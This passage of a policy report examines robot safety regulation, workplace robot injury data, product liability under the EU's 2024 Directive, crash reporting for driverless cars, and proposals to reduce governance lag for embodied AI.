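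Supporters of the American approach can fairly argue that it lets makers try new designs without waiting for a notified body or a delegated act, and that the fear of lawsuits pushes them to build safe machines. That deterrent depends on injured people being able to prove what the machine did.

### The three systems compared

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before sale | usually the maker; an outside body for some learned systems with a safety function | not settled for the planned humanoid standards | the maker, often because customers insist; the FCC for radio and, since July 2026, foreign production |
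| What is binding | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027; AI duties for high-risk machinery due by 2 August 2028 | general product law; nine mandatory humanoid standards planned | employers' duties and general consumer product law; robot standards are voluntary |
| What happens to learned behaviour | must stay within a defined task and space, leave records and remain correctable | planned rules on algorithms and emotional dependence; no reported limits on learning after sale | no specific rule before sale |

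A robot arm that has learned to stop for people in orange vests may not stop for a visitor in a grey coat, and who has to check for this depends on where the arm is sold. In the EU, a notified body might ask what was in the training images if the authorities adopt the broad reading of "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, the maker has to identify the problem itself. China's planned standard on mechanical safety might include a test with differently dressed people, but only for humanoids, so it would not cover the arm. In the United States, the first party with a legal duty to consider the risk would probably be the employer, who knows less about the training images than anyone else involved.

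## Accident reports, liability and public records once machines are in use

An employer may not discover that a robot arm stops only for people in orange vests until it hits someone. The consequences depend on whether anyone records the accident, who pays the injured person, and whether an authority acts before the same model hurts someone else. Accident records are patchy for factories, which have used robots for more than sixty years, and there are almost none for homes.

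### Deaths and injuries on record

The fullest count of deaths comes from the United States. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies 41 deaths involving robots in the government's census of fatal work injuries, or one to two a year over 26 years. For comparison, 5,070 American workers died of injuries of all kinds in 2024, according to Manufacturing Dive. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved fixed robots, and in 32 the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. In at least 24 cases somebody was maintaining the robot, often to clear a jam, clean a sensor or find a fault. These jobs take people inside the fence that protects them while the robot works normally.

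The true number of deaths is probably higher. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", which would have missed any description that mentioned only a "machine". Deaths hardly rose between the first 13 years (19) and the last 13 (22), although robots became much more common. The descriptions became fuller over time, so the search probably missed a larger share of the early deaths. If so, the risk per robot fell even faster than the recorded deaths indicate.

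Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved at most a week off work. Cuts and bruises were the most frequent injuries. Claims from six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work made up about half of the $8.3 million in costs. Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and the researchers think better safety standards helped. But Ohio also lost many factory jobs in that time, and the study has no count of robots from which to calculate a rate.

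*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that American employers must file. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

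| Source | Robot cases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US census of fatal work injuries | 41 deaths, 1992–2017 | deaths outside work; descriptions that don't mention a robot |
| Ohio compensation claims | 1,076 claims, 2001–2020 | about a third of Ohio's workers; injuries for which nobody claimed |
| US severe injury reports | 77 accidents, 2015–2022 | 22 of 54 states and territories; anything short of a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye |
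| Korean accident reports | 369 accidents, 2009–2019 | accidents outside work |

*Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same data, describes the gaps in the severe injury reports. Workers also fail to report many injuries. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70% of all work injuries. It also warns against reading much into rates for small groups. Very few people train elephants, so a few deaths make the job look extremely dangerous, but in most years nobody dies and it looks like one of the safest. The same applies to humanoid robots. A single death this year would make them look far more dangerous than robot arms, and a year without deaths would make them look harmless.

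### How three accidents happened

In 1984 a man with 15 years' experience in die casting entered the area around a robot that removed parts from a casting machine. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* reports that he had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier. He did not shut off the power, and the robot, moving as programmed, crushed him against a steel safety bar. This was the first robot death that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated.

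A driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old worker at a water bottling company in Washington State in 2015. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the forklift detected an obstacle, sounded an alarm and stopped. The worker probably knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view, to pull off a piece of plastic. When he removed it, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions said to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and the investigators recommended better procedures, training and spot checks. These would help, but the forklift's design also made the accident possible, because it restarted once its sensor was clear, even though someone could still be under the forks. Requiring someone to press a restart button would have prevented the death.

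Schoonover and colleagues also describe a remotely controlled demolition robot that pinned its operator to a wall after he bumped the controller on his waist against the machine while moving a cable. He had the means to direct and stop the robot, but was injured by a command he gave by accident.

Each of these accidents happened during an interruption or a change of position, when a person came close to a machine that still had power, and none required a machine that could learn.

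### Whether robots make work safer

Accident counts don't include the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compares injury rates across American commuting zones from 2005 to 2011, using the same kind of exposure measure as Acemoglu and Restrepo. Workplaces where exposure was higher by 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.8. Because these are rates per worker, the fall isn't simply due to there being fewer workers.

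The data cover about 80,000 of 7.5 million workplaces, overrepresent hazardous industries and end in 2011, before mobile robots spread through warehouses. The same difference in exposure was also associated with 10.5% more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which would not appear in accident registers as robot-related. Gihleb and colleagues found no such harm to mental health in Germany, probably because robots did not cause mass job losses there.

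The results for warehouses are less favourable. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries in robotised warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries are those that make people miss work, such as broken bones, while non-severe ones are mostly sprains and strains that may lead to lighter duties. Robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, but some workers then had to pick two to three times as many items an hour. If a warehouse had four injuries of each kind per 100 workers before the robots, it would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries afterwards, raising the total from 8 to 9.5.

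The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reported a worse result. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites its figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotised sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's working conditions, but its result probably differs from that of Burtch and colleagues mainly because it counts injuries that require lighter duties as serious, while they class many of these as non-severe. Both sets of figures are consistent with fewer broken bones and more strained backs and wrists at robotised sites.

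In *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic studied manufacturing in 18 EU countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries. In Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025), they report that this link appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong or medium protection for workers. They found no clear link elsewhere. They suggest that firms competing on cost may use robots to speed up work without spending more on training.

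A factory robot arm that takes over spray painting probably makes work safer, while a cart that brings shelves to a picker may only replace one kind of injury with another. The pace of work affects injuries, so a works council that negotiates pace is also negotiating injury risk.

### What nobody records

None of these figures includes homes, where most of the world's robots now go. Someone who trips over a robot vacuum cleaner may tell only a doctor, who may record the broken wrist but not the robot. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a South Korean woman who was napping on the floor. The case became known because she couldn't free herself and had to call the emergency services. If one in 10,000 of the 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025 seriously injured somebody within a year, there would be about 3,400 injuries, none of them counted in robot statistics.

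Since December 2024, EU rules on consumer products have required makers to notify authorities of accidents that cause death or serious harm. In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that its product may have a dangerous defect. Both duties begin only when the company learns of the accident or possible defect. A robot could detect a collision through its force sensors and report it automatically, but the maker would then receive more data from inside the home.

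Reports of near misses are even harder to find than reports of accidents. Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), a law firm's note, mentions reports of a humanoid that malfunctioned and struck a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

Companies' annual filings are not a reliable record of robot accidents. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear spray, and 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checked Amazon's annual filings from before and after the accident and found no mention of harm from AI in either. This isn't surprising, because annual filings are meant to inform investors about risks to the company.

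A standard code for robots in injury records would be a cheap improvement. Layne reported that US statisticians were considering one. Hospitals could use it too. Investigators could use the identity numbers that China plans for humanoids to trace accidents involving the same model.

### Fault and defects

Hill Dickinson asks whether the maker, the operator or the software provider is responsible when a robot causes harm. For injuries at work, an insurance scheme often pays first. Ohio's scheme pays whether or not anyone was careless. In return, workers usually can't sue their employer, though they may sue the robot's maker.

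Outside such schemes, the basic rule is fault, meaning the injured person has to prove that somebody's carelessness caused the injury. This works well against a manager who removed a fence to save time, but badly when a learned model makes the mistake, because its developers may have tested it with reasonable care and still not noticed that it was detecting vests. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ. The patient has been harmed, but may be unable to find out whether the hospital, the maker or the developer of the model made the mistake.

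Under product liability, the maker of a defective product must compensate anyone the defect injures, even if the maker was careful. The usual justification is that the maker can prevent defects better than its customers can, and can spread the cost of accidents over all the units it sells. The EU has had such a rule since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability covers software, including AI models and updates, and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Robots placed on the market earlier remain under the old rules, so two identical machines may come under different laws.

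### One claim under the new Directive

Suppose a man in Lyon buys a Chinese-made humanoid robot in 2027. A year later, the maker sends an update that changes how the robot kneels. Two weeks later, the robot falls over in his kitchen, breaks his leg and smashes his tablet.

He first needs someone to sue. The maker is liable but may be hard to pursue in China, so the Directive also makes the company that imported the robot into the EU liable. If the fault lies in an AI model that another company supplied as a component, that company is liable too. He can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

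He has to prove his injury, the defect and the link between them. The evidence is probably in logs on the maker's servers. If he can show that his claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose it, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, and a robot toppling over while unloading a dishwasher would seem to count as one. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if he shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

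The maker cannot avoid liability here by showing that the robot was not defective when sold, because the maker's own update caused the defect. Nor could it use this defence if it had failed to supply a necessary security update. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence. If the man had been pushing the robot for fun, the court could reduce his compensation. If an intruder had exploited a security flaw to make the robot fall, the maker would still owe him the full amount.

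He can recover his medical costs, lost earnings and the price of the tablet, unless he used the tablet only for work. The Directive doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself, so he has to claim the €20,000 he paid for the robot from the seller. He has three years to claim under the Directive from the time he learned of the damage, the defect and who was liable. These claims normally expire ten years after the sale.

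Makers may sometimes have to pay for accidents they didn't cause, because disproving a defect in a learned model can be as hard as proving one, but unlike the victim they have the logs and the engineers. The Directive also leaves out some of the harms people fear most. A leak of pictures from the robot's camera does not by itself give the victim a claim, although data protection law may. If an employee of the maker hits somebody by mistake while driving the robot remotely, the robot may not be defective, and the victim would have to rely on the rules about fault. The moral crumple zone could then return, with the employee blamed for an accident caused by a poor connection or a long shift.

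### Robots as legal persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution listed this as one option alongside compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots.

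Making a robot a legal person is less strange than it sounds, because a company is one too, without having a body or feelings. A victim could sue the robot without working out which of its makers made the mistake. But a company has owners who put in money and directors who make decisions, while a robot would have only what somebody gave it. If the maker gave each robot €20,000, a victim who lost €500,000 would recover only 4% of it. Giving every robot €500,000 would cost far more than the robot itself. Pooling smaller contributions from thousands of robots would work, but that is insurance, which doesn't require the robot to be a legal person.

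In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and AI signed an open letter against the proposal to give robots legal personality. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality suited them. Critics also feared that makers would use this status to escape liability. Makers have less reason to prevent accidents if the robot pays for them. The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, stating that AI systems have no legal personality, and the 2024 Directive holds companies liable instead.

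### Recalls and insurance

A recall can prevent further injuries, whereas compensation is paid only after someone has been hurt. In the EU, a company that recalls a dangerous consumer product must normally offer customers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Reaching the owners is difficult. If a company recalls 50,000 robot lawnmowers and 40% of the owners respond, 30,000 dangerous machines remain in use. Connected robots are easier to correct because the maker can update their software overnight while it is still in business, but an update can't fix a mechanical fault such as a cracked joint.

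Insurance ensures that there is money to compensate victims. Drivers have to insure their cars, but the owner of a home humanoid generally doesn't have to insure it. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 offers a model for robots. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without waiting for companies to settle whose software was at fault, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

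Insurers need accident data to set premiums. If one humanoid in 1,000 injures someone each year and the average claim is €30,000, insurance has to cost at least €30 per robot a year. If the insurer knows only that the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, that minimum could be anywhere from €3 to €300. It will probably charge near the upper end or refuse cover. Better records would therefore help careful makers, whose customers now pay for that uncertainty.

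### Crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars are one example of compulsory reporting. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and many of the lesser ones monthly. A 2025 amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days. The regulator published the reports.

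In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which braked but hit her as well. The software misclassified this as a side collision and tried to pull over to safety, dragging her about six metres under the car. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. The company later recalled 950 cars to change the software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. A reporting duty therefore needs penalties and access to the original recordings to check the reports, because companies have a reason to leave out facts that could harm them.

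The published reports have other weaknesses. Companies could black out parts of their descriptions as confidential. The order also didn't require them to report the total distance driven, so readers can't tell from the reports which company is safest. A company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 1 million.

Extending such a system to warehouse carts and factory humanoids would be fairly simple. Companies could report any injury that happens within 30 seconds of a robot moving, along with the robot's operating hours, which would give regulators the injury rate they lack. Home robots would be harder to cover, because a child's bruise leaves no evidence such as a police report or a damaged bumper.

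### Too early or too late

Even good accident reports may arrive too late to change much. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work and lives around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Humanoids are at the early stage. Regulators could still require every home humanoid to kneel before it loses power, at little cost to an industry that sold thousands of machines in 2025, but they have almost no accidents to show whether that is the right rule. In ten years they may have that evidence, but by then millions of robots that can't kneel may be in use.

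Governments have changed well-established technologies, for example by removing lead from petrol, though only after decades of harm. Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to reverse. For robots, this supports rules such as requiring a review after a fixed number of years or requiring safety parts to be replaceable.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies the problem to robots that run on general AI models. Shaoshan Liu directs research on embodied AI at a robotics institute in Shenzhen. He argues that governance lag is a greater risk than job loss, because it determines whether anyone notices and limits job loss, accidents and concentrated power. He divides the lag into three:

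- **The observational lag** is the time until authorities can reliably see where robots are working and what they change.
- **The institutional lag** is the time from a verified signal to a real response, such as a formal review or an enforceable duty. Public statements and consultations don't count.
- **The distributive lag** is the time until support reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

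Liu gives three reasons why embodied AI makes the lag worse. Makers can reuse one model in many kinds of robot, so an improvement could spread quickly. Robots take over tasks before they eliminate jobs, and employment statistics record only whether someone has a job. The companies that control the models may also be far from the affected workplaces. Liu acknowledges that such systems are mostly still in research, pilots or early sales, so rapid spread is only a possibility for now. The second reason already applies, since employment statistics would not show that a picker now handles three times as many items an hour.

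His claim that the delay is the biggest risk is harder to assess. Delay does no harm unless there is something to respond to, and a government that sees a problem quickly may still respond badly. But he does show why delay makes the other risks worse, which is reason enough to try to shorten it.

### Liu's four remedies

Liu proposes that large robot users, robot installers and platform operators file regular reports. These would list the system and model version, the maker, the site, the tasks affected, the robots' operating hours, and changes in the work and the workforce.

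He also wants duties along the whole supply chain, because "responsibility must follow control". The model supplier, the firm that sets up the robots and the warehouse that uses them would each have to disclose different things, and records would link each model version to its results. The EU's Product Liability Directive already does something similar for injuries by making both the maker and the supplier of a defective component liable, but it doesn't cover lost work or market power.

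Reported figures that cross a threshold set in advance would trigger a response, such as notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, or a competition review. Adjustment funds, paid for by employers or by a charge linked to robot use, would then automatically support affected workers, for example by making up part of the difference if a new job pays less.

In Liu's warehouse example, a review starts if robot hours rise by more than 20% in a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. A warehouse would meet this test if its robot hours rose from 100,000 to 125,000 in a year (25%) while its picking hours fell from 200,000 to 176,000 (12%). A review also starts if one platform controls more than half of the automated work capacity in a regional market. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative and has not tested them.

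### Gaming, cost and trade secrets

A manager can avoid the review by automating gradually. If robot hours rise by 19% and picking hours fall by 9% every year, neither passes its threshold, but after three years robot hours are up by 69% and picking hours down by 25%. She could also buy robots that do twice as much per hour, reclassify pickers as quality checkers, or replace them with agency staff whose hours the report omits. Liu expects some gaming and suggests tamper-resistant data from the machines, outside checks and regular changes to the thresholds. A limit on the total change over three years would prevent gradual avoidance, and counting the goods robots move as well as their hours would account for faster machines.

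Honest firms could also trigger pointless reviews. A small warehouse that goes from two robots to three increases its robot hours by about 50%, and its worker hours may have fallen because it lost a customer. This matters less if the trigger starts only a short review, not a penalty.

A more serious weakness is that the trigger would miss the best-documented harm in robotised warehouses. If pickers work the same hours at two or three times the speed and get more sprains, the trigger isn't met because worker hours haven't fallen. Liu's reports would include safety incidents, but his example trigger doesn't use them. Adding a threshold for injuries per 100 workers would fix this, though it would give managers a reason to discourage workers from reporting sprains.

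Reporting is a heavier burden for small businesses. If a report takes a manager two days every quarter, at €400 a day, it costs €3,200 a year, which is minor for a warehouse with 100 pickers but not for a bakery with one robot arm. Liu would therefore scale the duties to the size and risk of the installation. The adjustment fund costs more. A charge of 40 cents per robot hour would raise €50,000 a year from the example warehouse. The 24,000 lost picking hours equal about 14 full-time jobs. If each of those workers finds a job that pays €6,000 a year less, and the fund covers half the difference for two years, it pays out €84,000 and collects €100,000 over those two years. But the charge is in effect a robot tax, and because it is levied per hour, it favours faster robots, which also escape the trigger. Liu accepts that a badly set charge could discourage useful robots.

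Trade secrets are a fair concern, because a rival could estimate a warehouse's capacity from its robot hours. Liu would restrict access to detailed data and publish only totals. Totals can still reveal too much when there are few firms. If a region has only two operators, each can subtract its own figures from the total to learn the other's. The totals would then have to cover a larger region or be published later. Protecting trade secrets is not a good reason to withhold the detailed data from the regulator.

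The reports could also pile up unread. A trigger shortens the institutional lag only if the law requires a named authority to finish its review by a deadline and publish its decision. Liu's definition of a real response would be a good test of whether the authority had done so.

His system would not cover homes, since families can't be expected to file reports on their robots. Makers would instead have to report how many robots are in use, how many hours they run and every serious injury they learn of. Hospitals could check those reports against their own records if the records had a code for robots.
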